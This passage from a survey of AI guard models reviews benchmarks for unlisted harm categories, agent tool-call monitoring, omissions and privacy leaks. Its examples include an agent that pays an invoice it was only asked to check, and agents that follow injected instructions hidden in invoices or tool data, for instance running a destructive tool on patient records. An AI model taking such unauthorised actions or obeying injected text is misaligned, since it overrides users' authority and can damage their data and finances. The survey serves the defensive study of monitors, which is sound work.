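| Average (calculated) | 26.4% | 43.0% | 49.4% | 62.3% |

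Yu and colleagues claim a 52.6% improvement in detecting missing categories. ProGuard-7B's average is only 19 percentage points above GPT-4o-mini's, a relative gain of 45%, and it is unclear how they reached the higher figure.

They attribute the low scores of Gemini and GPT-4o-mini to the models' tendency to force unsafe content into a listed category. Neither model is current, and the comparison includes no other guards, so it doesn't show how well Llama Guard or a guard that reads a policy would do.

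How good ProGuard's F1 of 62.3% is depends on how the researchers calculated it. Suppose half the items belong to removed categories. A guard that always answered "no category fits" would score 66.7%, higher than ProGuard, if F1 treats that answer as the positive one, but 33.3% if F1 averages over both answers. Separate figures for precision and recall would show how ProGuard compares with such a guard.

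The naming score is the same similarity reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The averages below are calculated from the seven published scores.

| Benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | ProGuard-3B | ProGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 13.0 | 1.5 | 20.9 | 21.4 |
| Three with ProGuard's own taxonomy | 6.8 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 26.1 |
| Four with other taxonomies | 17.6 | 2.6 | 16.7 | 17.8 |

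The claimed 64.8% improvement in description is the relative gain from Gemini's 13.0 to ProGuard-7B's 21.4. Almost all of that gain comes from the benchmarks that use ProGuard's own taxonomy, whose synonyms shaped the reward during training. On the other four benchmarks, for which the researchers wrote new synonym banks, the two models are practically tied. The results section of the project's web page contains a more modest claim, that ProGuard's naming "approaches" that of closed models.

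The measure also favours ProGuard, which was trained to maximise this reward. GPT-4o-mini's near-zero score is suspicious, since it did better than Gemini at detecting that a category was missing. It may have written category names in a form that the reward doesn't account for.

### Missing from the list but present in training

A guard may still know a category from training after it is removed from the prompt. ProGuard's training data included examples of all 11 categories, and because the removals were random, a category missing from one prompt would have appeared in others. The guard could therefore learn the name "Copyright" from one prompt and supply it when another prompt omitted it. The other benchmarks don't use the exact names, but their harms, such as hate speech, self-harm and sexual content, are also familiar. The test therefore measures how well a guard detects that a list is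 incomplete, which is easier than recognising a harm that was absent from its training.

A held-out category test would be harder, provided that the researchers also deleted the category from the synonym banks. The labels would also need care, because three models voted on the category of each training example and were told to write "None" if no category applied. ProGuard also uses "None" for safe content, so an item with a harm outside the taxonomy could have entered the data as harmless.

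Two of ProGuard's published answers show that success at one of the three tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. In one, the image shows a hand holding a knife close to another hand. The guard's reasoning mentions accidental injury, which no category in the prompt covers, but it answers "Self-Harm and Suicide" instead of proposing a new category name. This answer is inconsistent with the guard's reasoning, though it may match the dataset's label.

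In the other example, a user asks what kind of unethical confinement a rusty cage in a photo of dogs might suggest. The prompt lists no categories, and ProGuard supplies a sensible one, "Animal Cruelty". But it also flags the question as unsafe, even though the user seems worried about the dogs.

### "Other" as a category

A simpler method is to include a catch-all category, such as the "Other" label in AEGIS2.0. Ghosh and colleagues drew nine categories from it, each with few examples. Most were new only to that taxonomy, since fraud, malware, copyright and misinformation appear on other lists. Some may have come from the team's supplementary list rather than the annotators.

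The team then tested whether naming these nine harms in the prompt helps a guard. They trained guards from Llama-3.1-8B on the same examples, with the same safe and unsafe labels, but used two versions of the prompt. The first listed the 12 core categories and put the other nine under "Other". The second listed all 21 by name.

| Training data | Average F1, nine harms under "Other" | Average F1, nine harms named |
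|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| AEGIS2.0 with added refusals | 81.3% | 80.8% |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a more detailed taxonomy makes the guard better at telling safe from unsafe. In their second comparison, though, the advantage disappeared once the training data included examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests. Using a catch-all category therefore seems to make the guard little worse at flagging harm, but an operator who sees "Other" has to read the text to find out what the harm was.

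Both guards had seen examples of all nine harms, so they may have learned "Other" as a label for just those nine. A separate test would have to check whether a guard also uses the label for a tenth harm.

### "Needs Caution"

In AEGIS2.0, the majority label was "Needs Caution", which marks ambiguous cases, for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labelled examples (13%). It was safe for 10,196 examples and unsafe for 15,012.

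The "Needs Caution" label was meant to let each developer decide how to treat doubtful cases. A gaming assistant could treat them as safe, because its users might expect dark humour, while a business product could block them. In all of their experiments, however, Ghosh and colleagues counted these cases as safe and left the stricter version for future work. As a result, annotators had doubts about more than a quarter of the human-labelled examples that the guards learned to pass. If an annotator suspected an unlisted harm and chose "Needs Caution", the example was still labelled "safe".

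The guard's prompt doesn't match this choice, because it lists "Needs Caution" among the *unsafe* categories, next to "Other". Hoover and colleagues kept the label there when they later adapted the prompt for their comparison. A developer who wants the label to affect what the guard blocks would have to change the training labels as well as the prompt.

The guard in *SafeAtlas-VL* keeps more of the uncertainty in its output by returning a continuous risk score along with one of five labels. An operator can then send cases with mid-range scores to a human reviewer. This helps with an unlisted harm only if the guard gives it a mid-range score.

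### Finding new harms in Reddit posts

Annotators can describe only the harms in the texts they receive, and dataset builders choose those texts. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for harms in what people write about AI on the discussion site Reddit. They used an LLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to build a taxonomy in four steps:

1. It filtered 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and kept 575,000 that seemed to concern AI harms.
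2. It summarised each post and extracted short phrases such as "API token leaks", about 1.6 million in all.
3. It merged similar phrases, 200 at a time, until about 43,000 remained.
4. It arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without seeing any existing taxonomy.

The researchers compared the Reddit taxonomy with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert taxonomy with 24 subdomains. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of them, partly covered 8 and missed 3. It also included harms that the MIT list lacks, such as algorithms that set unfair pay for gig workers, the use of people's data for training without their consent, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion or changes its personality.

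Existing lists leave out harms that people care about, but a guard can't detect many of them. A company's decision to retire a companion isn't a prompt or a response, so a guard has nothing to flag. The most common category, at 45% of posts, was user frustration, much of it about routine faults. The 14% of posts about psychological distress are more relevant because they include dependence on chatbots, which might show up in a conversation even if no single message breaks a rule.

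The method is weakest on rare harms. Step 4 discards more than half of the merged phrases because few posts mention them. The resulting list doesn't explicitly include weapons development, and it omits the concentration of power entirely. Rowe and colleagues found some posts on the missing topics, but too few to justify a category. Reddit's users also tend to be younger, male, American and highly educated. An expert list and a public one are therefore likely to have different gaps, so they are worth comparing.

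The filter's reported precision of 0.70 and recall of 0.97 also imply that, in a check of 100 posts, it was wrong about 15 of the 50 it kept and 1 of the 50 it rejected. That recall is probably too high, because rejected posts outnumber kept ones by about nine to one in the full collection. If 1 in 50 rejected posts concerned a harm, the filter missed about 100,000 such posts and its recall was nearer 0.80. Both recall figures are uncertain because they depend on a single error.

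Developers can use a taxonomy built this way to decide which categories to add, but the posts make poor training data for a guard model. Someone who complains that an AI agent deleted their files usually describes the damage, whereas a guard model would have to recognise the commands that caused it.

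## Agent actions

A guard model that monitors an AI agent has to judge the agent's tool calls, which can read files, send messages, move money or run code. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent that pays the correct supplier the correct amount on an invoice that the user only wanted reconciled.

With some invented details, the agent trajectory might look like this:

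1. The user asks the agent to check a £620 invoice for paper against the company's purchase order.
2. The agent opens both documents. Each lists 40 boxes at the same price.
3. The agent calls a payment tool with the supplier's account number and the amount.
4. The agent tells the user that the figures match and that it has paid the bill.

A guard model that read these messages one at a time would flag none of them. The payment is unsafe because the user only asked the agent to check something. Other details can also change the verdict.

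| Details | Where the harm lies | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked only for a check | The user's authorisation | Unsafe |
| The user asked the agent to pay, and the documents match | Nowhere | Safe |
| The user asked the agent to pay if the documents match, but the order lists only 30 boxes | The earlier steps | Unsafe |
| The user asked the agent to pay, but the account number comes from an instruction hidden in the invoice | The call's arguments | Unsafe |
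| The user asked the agent to pay, but the tool also publishes the company's bank details | The tool | Unsafe |

A list of harmful subjects is little help in judging an agent's actions. For example, the MLCommons taxonomy covers theft and fraud, but an agent that pays a genuine bill without permission has not clearly committed either.

### Judging one step at a time

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, which tests whether a guard can judge a tool call before the agent makes it. The guard sees the user's request, the earlier steps, the available tools and the proposed call. The test steps come from agents running on three existing benchmarks, AgentHarm, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentDojo. A fourth dataset, AgentAlign, supplies only training data. The labelling rules differ between the test sources.

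| Source | Origin of the harm | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | A malicious user | Calls to explicitly harmful tools | Other calls made for a malicious request | All calls made for a harmless request |
| ASB | An injected instruction | Calls to aggressive attack tools | Calls to milder attack tools | Calls to normal tools |
| AgentDojo | An injected instruction | Calls that serve the injected task and change something | None | Calls that serve the user's task |

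In one AgentHarm example, the user wants an agent to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. Making the video is controversial, and posting it is unsafe. In an ASB example, a counselling agent follows an injected instruction and runs a tool called DestructiveMaintenance on a patient's records. That call is unsafe. The agent's next call, which looks up the relationship advice the user wanted, is safe.

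Mou and colleagues report results in a strict mode, which counts controversial steps as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. The table gives F1 and then recall, both in strict mode.

| Model | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every step (calculated) | 83.6% / 100% | 65.3% / 100% | 44.8% / 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 (chat guard) | 86.4% / 81.3% | 24.8% / 15.5% | 33.3% / 21.9% |
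| Qwen3Guard-8B (chat guard) | 86.3% / 85.0% | 13.6% / 7.6% | 3.2% / 1.7% |
| GPT-4o (general model) | 84.8% / 96.2% | 63.0% / 60.1% | 56.6% / 100% |
| Qwen3-8B (general model) | 58.9% / 45.5% | 38.9% / 26.5% | 72.3% / 92.3% |
| ShieldAgent-THU (agent guard) | 82.6% / 95.6% | 54.4% / 52.3% | 58.9% / 97.2% |
| Safiron (agent guard) | 45.9% / 31.8% | 39.8% / 33.0% | 52.8% / 56.3% |
| TS-Guard (agent guard) | 90.2% / 97.0% | 94.8% / 93.9% | 86.2% / 89.5% |

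### Why Llama Guard 3's scores drop

Llama Guard 3 does well on AgentHarm and badly on the other two datasets because only AgentHarm puts the harm in the user's request, the kind of text that chat guards learn to judge. In strict mode, every tool call made for a malicious request counts as unsafe and every call made for a harmless one counts as safe, so a guard could score 100% by judging the request alone.

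Llama Guard 3 seems to have based its verdicts heavily on the request and only slightly on the call. Its scores in the two modes imply that it flagged 85% of calls to harmful tools, 79% of other calls made for malicious requests, and 18% of calls made for harmless requests.

In ASB and AgentDojo, the user's own task is harmless, and the injected instruction can also sound routine. In the counselling example, the instruction is to keep a patient's data intact during a system update, and the clearest warning is in the tool's name and description. AgentDojo's attacks contain fewer clues because they use ordinary tools, such as one for sending email, with harmful arguments.

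The prompts may also have contributed to the drop. Mou and colleagues gave the existing guards their original prompts but gave the general models TS-Guard's prompt, which explains how injected instructions work and lists nine risks, including financial loss and unauthorised action. Llama Guard 3 may therefore have failed because it had no relevant rule, because it couldn't judge tool calls, or both. Running it again with the nine risks in its prompt would help separate these explanations.

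On AgentDojo, GPT-4o caught every unsafe step but also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues suggest that an injected instruction anywhere in the history is enough to make many models flag a harmless call.

The threshold explains part of this. GPT-4o could rate a call 0, 0.5 or 1. AgentDojo has no controversial steps, so switching to loose mode changes only whether a 0.5 counts as a flag. In loose mode, where only a 1 counts, GPT-4o's false alarm rate falls to about 21%, and it still catches 99% of unsafe steps. The same switch lowers TS-Guard's recall from 89% to 53%.

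Mou and colleagues trained TS-Guard from a general 7-billion-parameter model on 2,193 labelled steps. It learned to judge whether the request is malicious, whether the tool call is linked to an attack, and how harmful the call is, with each correct answer earning a third of the reward. TS-Guard had the best F1 on all three datasets in strict mode. However, its training data included three of ASB's ten domains, with similar attacks, so AgentHarm and AgentDojo are better tests of how it handles unfamiliar data.

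False alarms can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. On AgentDojo, an agent built on GPT-4o carried out 56.2% of injected tasks without a guard and about 1% with TS-Guard. The agent completed 26.9% of the users' tasks without a guard, but 20.8% when the system ended any run that TS-Guard flagged. When the system instead gave the agent TS-Guard's explanation and let it continue, it completed 42.8%.

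### Existing guards on TraceSafe and ATBench

Some harms become clear only over several steps. TraceSafe and ATBench, two benchmarks from 2026, therefore require one verdict on each complete trajectory. TraceSafe has 2,250 trajectories, 1,080 of them unsafe. Its developers made the unsafe ones by altering harmless trajectories in twelve ways. One alteration has the agent pass the user's access token to a tool that did not request it. ATBench has 1,000 trajectories, 497 of them unsafe, most often because of the agent's own mistakes or an injected instruction.

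Jiao and Anderson ran three guards on these two benchmarks and four others. The table gives macro-F1.

| Guard | TraceSafe | ATBench | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything safe (calculated) | 34.2% | 33.5% | – |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 34.6% | 36.3% | 40.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.2% | 39.8% | 51.8% |
| AgentDoG-4B | 43.3% | 61.3% | 61.1% |

Qwen3Guard did barely better than a guard that labels everything safe. AgentDoG, which was trained on agent trajectories, did much better on ATBench, but its training data came from the same generation process as the benchmark. On TraceSafe, AgentDoG scored lower than Llama Guard 3, so training on trajectories doesn't guarantee good results on a new set of agent harms.

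TraceSafe also uses an unusually broad definition of "unsafe". In 630 of its 1,080 unsafe trajectories, the problem is a mismatch between the agent's action and the tool's interface, such as an invented argument or an ambiguous parameter. Many operators would consider some of these software faults, and a chat guard that passes them may be applying its own policy correctly.

Better thresholds would recover some of the missed cases. When Jiao and Anderson tuned the threshold separately for each benchmark, Qwen3Guard's macro-F1 on part of TraceSafe rose from 34.7% to 64.9%, and Llama Guard 3's score on part of ATBench rose from 38.9% to 61.0%. But tuning isn't possible for a harm that nobody has noticed.

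### The same case in several formats

A guard may fail on trajectories because the harms are new or because it has never seen a familiar harm in that format. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the format. The researchers had an LLM rewrite each of 1,000 cases from four chat datasets, including WildGuard and BeaverTails, as a longer conversation, as a single agent's trajectory and as an exchange between several agents. For example, a request for private data might become a tool call that retrieves the data.

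They then trained a small guard, also called UniGuard, from the 600-million-parameter Qwen3Guard. Part of the training loss brings together the guard's internal representations of the same case in different formats:

−ln [exp(sₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(sₐ/τ)]

sₚ is the similarity between two versions of one case that have the same label. The sum covers that match and other examples in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. If τ is 0.1, the matching version has a similarity of 0.5, and two unrelated examples have 0.4 and 0.3, the loss is about 0.41. If training raises the matching version's similarity to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.02.

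Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on ATBench, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench. In PolicyGuardBench, the guard decides whether a trajectory breaks a given policy. DynaBench is the set of conversations with company rules. The scores are F1 for unsafe items.

| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, before training | 9.83% | 4.26% | 56.67% |
| UniGuard, without the loss above | 42.58% | 37.61% | 64.42% |
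| UniGuard | 66.40% | 64.78% | 74.93% |
| UniGuard, with added policy text | 66.54% | 70.26% | 75.32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.30% | 59.53% | 13.19% |
| AgentDoG-4B | 71.10% | 60.64% | 65.92% |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.05% | 87.59% | 72.00% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.52% | 81.79% | 76.90% |

UniGuard improved greatly on all three benchmarks, while its average F1 on ordinary prompts and responses changed by less than half a point. The specialised guards were less consistent. PolicyGuard, which was best at judging trajectories against policies, scored only 7% on ATBench.

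UniGuard's F1 of 66.40% on ATBench is the same as a guard would get by flagging every trajectory, since 497 of the 1,000 are unsafe. The match could be a coincidence, but Pham and colleagues don't report the precision or recall needed to tell.

The training also made UniGuard's confidence more reliable. If a guard is 90% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 60 are right, its confidence is 30 points too high. On ATBench, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 49.2 points to 7.9. This helps an operator who wants people to review doubtful cases. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold on their own data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases without review. On ATBench, UniGuard decided 73% of cases at its threshold, while a version without the confidence training decided 34%.

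### Separating a new harm from a new format

The policy text in the fourth row of the table came from PolicyGuardBench's training set. Adding it raised UniGuard's score on PolicyGuardBench by 5.48 points, but its scores on ATBench and DynaBench by only 0.14 and 0.39. The guard seems mainly to have learned about the kinds of rules found in PolicyGuardBench. If it had learned to apply policies in general, its DynaBench score should have risen more, since each DynaBench example also includes a policy.

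Rewriting familiar cases in new formats therefore helped on all three benchmarks, while adding new rules helped mostly with similar rules. Pham and colleagues make a similar distinction and don't claim that UniGuard can handle entirely new kinds of harm.

However, the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of the new format from the effect of new harms. The LLM that rewrote the cases had instructions to include failures such as acting without approval, choosing an unsafe tool and trusting a tool's output too much. A chat request for a racist joke has no equivalent of acting without approval, so the rewritten trajectories may have taught the guard new harms too. Some of the improvement on ATBench could come from those harms.

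A cleaner test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could choose a harm that occurs in both chats and trajectories, such as writing malicious code, and train three guards.

| Guard | Malicious code in chats | Malicious code in trajectories | Other harms in trajectories | What a test on trajectories measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Performance on a familiar harm and format |
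| Harm missing from trajectories | Yes | No | Yes | Transfer of a familiar harm from chats |
| Harm missing everywhere | No | No | Yes | Performance on a new harm in a familiar format |

If only the last guard did badly, the developers would need examples of the harm, but these could be ordinary chats, which are much easier to collect than trajectories. If the second guard also did badly, the developers would need trajectories.

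### What an agent's text reveals about its actions

Some systems check only what an agent writes, assuming that any bad intentions will show in its text. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared this approach with checking each tool call before it runs. They work at Responsible AI Labs, which develops the guard they tested. They used 400 scenarios, involving tasks such as financial transactions and system administration, and four LLMs as agents.

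The table gives the number of unsafe tool calls that went ahead, calculated from the published percentages. Those percentages all fit a total of 250 scenarios per model, presumably the ones in which an unsafe call was possible.

| Model | No guard | Text check | Tool-call check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| GPT-5.3 | 42 | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 22 | 14 |
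| Total | 106 | 81 | 77 |

Checking the text prevented 14 of Claude's 20 unsafe calls but only 11 of the 86 made by the other three models. Verma and colleagues conclude that, for those three models, safe text is weak evidence of safe tool calls. Claude differed because it tended not to make a tool call when it refused in its text.

The two checks did not differ significantly overall, with 81 unsafe calls against 77 (p = 0.744). Even for the three models where the tool-call check did better, the difference of 15 calls could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for checking tool calls than the separate rows suggest.

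In 1,600 runs without a guard, only one agent refused in its text while making an unsafe call. In nearly all the other unsafe cases, the agent gave no refusal that could have served as a warning.

The study also found that GPT-5.3's ordinary written answers failed the developers' quality check less often than GPT-5.2's (9.4% against 17.0%), even though GPT-5.3 made about twice as many unsafe tool calls. A better overall score for text can therefore accompany worse behaviour with tools. The check covers qualities such as transparency and inclusivity as well as safety, so the lower failure rate doesn't show that GPT-5.3 writes less harmful text.

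### Detecting unsafe tool use from internal states

A model's activations may help when the text reveals too little. Jiao and Anderson tested this with pairs of trajectories that differ in one respect. For unsafe tool use, they took 180 pairs from TraceSafe in which every message and the final action are identical, and only the description of the tool that the agent calls differs. In one pair, the agent sends a username and password to a tool for logging in to Twitter. The safe version labels and explains both fields. The unsafe version calls them "u" and "p" without explanation, so the description doesn't show which field is secret.

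The test for harmful content used 258 pairs from another dataset, in which two agents face the same situation but only one produces something harmful. For each kind of risk, the average difference between the activations of the unsafe and safe versions served as a direction. The test measured how often the unsafe version of a held-out pair scored higher along that direction, where guessing would give 50%.

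The verdict scores of three guard models ranked more than 70% of the harmful-content pairs correctly but did no better than guessing on the tool-use pairs. Scores computed from activations ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly in the guard models and up to 98% in general LLMs. In Qwen3-4B, a general LLM, removing the same information from a tool that the agent never called had almost no effect, with 54% of pairs ranked as if the change were unsafe.

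This is good evidence that the models detect the change in the tool, but weaker evidence that they detect a harm, because the direction could represent "the tool in use has a poor description" and produce the same results. Jiao and Anderson also didn't run the altered tools, so the label refers to a possible hazard rather than actual damage.

The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were almost unrelated, and each did worse on the other's pairs. This complicates the earlier finding by Shah and colleagues that 55 narrow harms, all of them requests in text, seemed to share one direction. A signal that helps a guard model judge an unlisted request may therefore help little with an unlisted kind of tool use.

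Jiao and Anderson built TACIT, a detector that uses these activations. It passes the trajectory through its own LLM, so it doesn't need access to the agent's activations. The table gives macro-F1 for its most accurate version on Qwen3-4B, first after training on all six benchmarks and then with the test benchmark left out of training.

| Test benchmark | Trained on all six | Test benchmark left out | AgentDoG-4B |
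|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0% | 89.4% | 91.7% |
| TraceSafe | 86.5% | 48.3% | 43.3% |
| ATBench | 94.5% | 58.7% | 61.3% |
| ASSEBench | 89.8% | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7% | 57.3% | 49.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 56.2% | 41.5% |
| Average | 86.2% | 65.7% | 61.1% |

(The first column uses only the test portion of each benchmark, so small differences between columns mean little.)

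TACIT still had a higher average score than AgentDoG when its training excluded the test benchmark. But its score on TraceSafe fell to about chance, even though the tool-use pairs came from TraceSafe. Activations can contain information about a harm that a detector doesn't learn to use. As with Fomin's probe, results on familiar datasets greatly overstated performance on new ones.

### Editable rules for actions

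An operator can also add rules about actions instead of training on more examples. Hu, Jing and colleagues organise such rules as a tree in *Jev-Guard* (2026). The tree starts with four areas, content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance, and branches into 73 specific policies. Their guard, which is based on a 2-billion-parameter model, reviews an action in three stages:

1. The guard follows the branches that match the type of review requested, until it reaches one policy.
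2. It judges the action under that policy.
3. A separate check decides whether the agent has permission to act. This check doesn't use the result of stage 2.

The separation allows legitimate work with harmful material. If a security analyst asks an agent to save a phishing email as evidence, the guard can identify the email as phishing while the permission check lets the agent save it. A full review takes about a quarter of a second.

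Hu and colleagues tested whether the guard would follow edited rules without retraining. They changed rules such as those on who may receive data and how long a system may keep it. The edits changed the correct answer in 30 cases and left it the same in another 30. The guard outputs separate verdicts on whether an action complies with the policy and whether it is safe.

| Output | Correct when the answer should change | Correct when it should stay the same |
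|---|---|---|
| Complies or violates | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The first output sometimes failed to follow the edit. The second wrongly flagged six actions that kept data for 14 days, even though the rules allowed this. An operator would therefore get different errors depending on which output the system used. The 60 cases are too few to show how the guard would handle more complicated rules.

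Accuracy on familiar tasks also doesn't reliably predict accuracy on fine distinctions. The guard correctly judged 96.9% of individual functions in a dataset of vulnerable code, but its accuracy on a set of paired functions from the same dataset was 50.0%, no better than guessing.

Adding a policy to the tree is easy, but someone still has to request the right review. Each request leads to a single policy, so an action that raises both privacy and security concerns needs two reviews. If no policy covers a harm, the guard still has to choose one of the available branches and may reach an unrelated policy.

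### Harm by omission

An agent can also cause harm by failing to do something. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that added a "remember me" option to a website's login. The option worked, and no individual command the agent ran was forbidden. But the agent never added a server-side check to reject expired sessions, so an old login could remain usable after it should have ended.

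Feng and colleagues call this kind of missing action an unfulfilled obligation. They looked for such omissions in code that passed its functional tests on SusVibes, a benchmark for coding agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, an LLM, judged why each unsafe run had failed its security tests.

| Agent's model | Unsafe runs | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs with an unfulfilled obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 33.5% | 45.6% |
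| GLM-5.3 | 80.8% | 30.0% | 56.9% |

Some runs had both problems. Subtracting the second column from the first suggests that about 42% of DeepSeek's runs and 51% of GLM's were unsafe without any forbidden action. A guard that caught every forbidden action would still miss these runs. The exact shares are uncertain because the same flaw can sometimes be described as an omission ("the agent didn't add an expiry check") or an action ("the agent wrote an insecure login").

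ObligationBench tests guards on 240 real coding-agent trajectories, half with at least one unfulfilled obligation and half with none. The guard has to list everything the agent still needed to do. Recall is the share of the 339 missing actions that it lists.

| Model | Recall | Complete and correct lists | Runs with omissions detected | Runs without omissions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 9.2% | 93.3% | 79.2% |
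| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 9.2% | 90.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3% | 0.8% | 65.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 5.6% | 0.8% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 82.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.5% | 21.7% | 85.8% | 89.2% |

The strongest general models usually detected that something was missing but identified only about half of the missing actions. The existing guards did much worse, but they were trained to give a verdict or choose a category, not to list unfinished work. A yes-or-no question about whether anything was left undone would be a fairer test.

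Omissions were harder to find in longer runs. Average recall across five general models was 42.8% when the agent took at most four actions after the earliest obligation arose, and 25.5% when it took more than 16. Omissions are also a problem for guards that check one call at a time, because an omission produces no call to check and becomes a failure only when the agent finishes without acting.

The researchers trained ObligationGuard from Qwen3-8B on 40,000 synthetic examples, which raised recall from 15.3% to 57.5%. When ObligationGuard advised a coding agent about unfinished work, the agent completed 15.1% of tasks securely, up from 6.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training examples, drafted the benchmark's labels and judged whether each answer matched them. Two engineers checked the labels, but the results may still favour a guard that learned to describe omissions the way GPT-5.6 Sol does.

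A guard model that reads a written policy would need rules about what an agent must do as well as what it must not do. For example, a rule might require the agent to delete any decrypted copy of a backup before it finishes. ObligationBench gives models only the task and the trajectory, so its results don't show how much such rules would help.

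## Privacy leaks

When a user asks a chatbot for a stranger's home address, the harm is visible in the request. An assistant can also leak data that it holds legitimately. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent with access to the calendar of a user named John. When John asks for help with an email to his manager, the agent mentions in the email that he has been talking to other companies about a new job. This is a leak because the email goes to his manager, even though nobody requested private data and the email contains no address or account number.

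### Privacy categories in older datasets

WildGuardMix has one privacy topic for individuals and another for organisations and governments. Both are labels for harmful prompts, so they mainly cover requests, such as the RSafe paper's example of a prompt asking for Clark Kent's home address.

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF label a question and its answer together, so an answer that reveals private data can count as a violation. But the text rarely shows who is asking, how the assistant obtained the data, or what the person whose data it is agreed to. An annotator who saw "What is Anna Reed's diagnosis?" with a correct answer might well mark it unsafe, even if her doctor had asked. These datasets suit cases where a user asks for private data and the assistant provides it, but they can cover a disclosure to the wrong recipient only when the text includes the circumstances.

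Islam and Surdeanu report that LEG, their small guard model, had an F1 of 87.5% on WildGuardMix prompts about individuals' private information and 92.5% on prompts about sensitive organisational information. If these test sets contain only unsafe prompts, LEG flagged about 78% and 86% of them. LEG was trained on both topics, and neither was among the four deleted in the category-removal experiment. It also takes only prompts as input, so it would never receive the email to John's manager. The two scores measure how well LEG recognises requests on topics it was trained on and are not evidence about leaks.

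### Contextual integrity

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is a leak or a proper disclosure depends on the norms of the setting. Five features describe the flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as consent or confidentiality. Changing any one of them can affect whether the flow is a leak.

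Suppose a clinic's AI assistant writes, "Anna Reed began treatment for epilepsy in March." The sender, the subject and the type of information are the same in each row below.

| Recipient | Terms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A neurologist who is about to treat her | She told the clinic for the sake of her treatment | Proper |
| Her employer | She told the clinic for the sake of her treatment | Leak |
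| Her employer | She asked the clinic to tell her employer, so that she could get safer shifts | Proper |

A guard model that receives only the sentence has the same input in all three cases. If it always gives the same input the same score, it must either allow the leak or block two proper messages. On a test set where leaks and proper disclosures use identical sentences, its AUC would be 0.5, with ties counted as half. More training examples wouldn't help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell a leak from a proper disclosure.

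Such a guard could still look accurate. If one in 100 of these messages were a leak, a guard that passed every message would be right 99% of the time while missing every leak.

If the guard were told who the recipient is, it could distinguish the first row from the second, but not the second from the third. The recipient may also be hard to identify, since a reply that starts "Dear Tom" doesn't show that Tom is Anna's employer. Where the information came from can matter too. Shao and colleagues point out that it would be acceptable for the agent to mention John's job search if it had learned of it from the transcript of a meeting his manager attended.

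### Identifiers and known secrets

Many privacy filters look for identifiers, such as phone and card numbers. *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that finding one doesn't establish a leak, since doctors may share patients' records for treatment. Such a filter would flag a clinic for giving a patient's phone number to an ambulance crew but let through the email about John's job search.

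Checking whether a known secret leaked is also a separate task. To count leaks, Shao and colleagues listed the sensitive facts in each scenario and had a small LLM decide whether a reader could infer any of them from the agent's message. On 153 test cases, the LLM agreed with the majority of four human annotators 92% of the time.

That figure doesn't measure judgement about privacy, because people had already decided that sharing the facts would be wrong. At least two of three annotators had to consider a scenario privacy-sensitive before it entered the dataset. A deployed guard has no list of secrets to check against unless an operator supplies one.

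### Recognising a leak and avoiding one

PrivacyLens has 493 scenarios, drawn from US privacy rules, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowdworkers. Each is written as a bare statement of the five features, as a short story, and as an agent trajectory that stops just before the final message. Shao and colleagues asked LLMs whether sharing the information would be acceptable. In a separate test, the LLMs acted as the agent and wrote the final message.

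Each test used two prompts, an ordinary one and one that told the LLM to protect privacy. The table gives the results on trajectories, with the ordinary prompt first in each cell.

| Model | Leaks recognised when asked | Leaks when acting as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% / 100.0% | 38.3% / 37.3% |
| GPT-4 | 97.6% / 99.0% | 26.4% / 24.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.3% / 98.6% | 36.5% / 39.2% |
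| GPT-3.5 | 64.1% / 91.3% | 36.3% / 30.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.4% / 71.8% | 21.3% / 20.5% |

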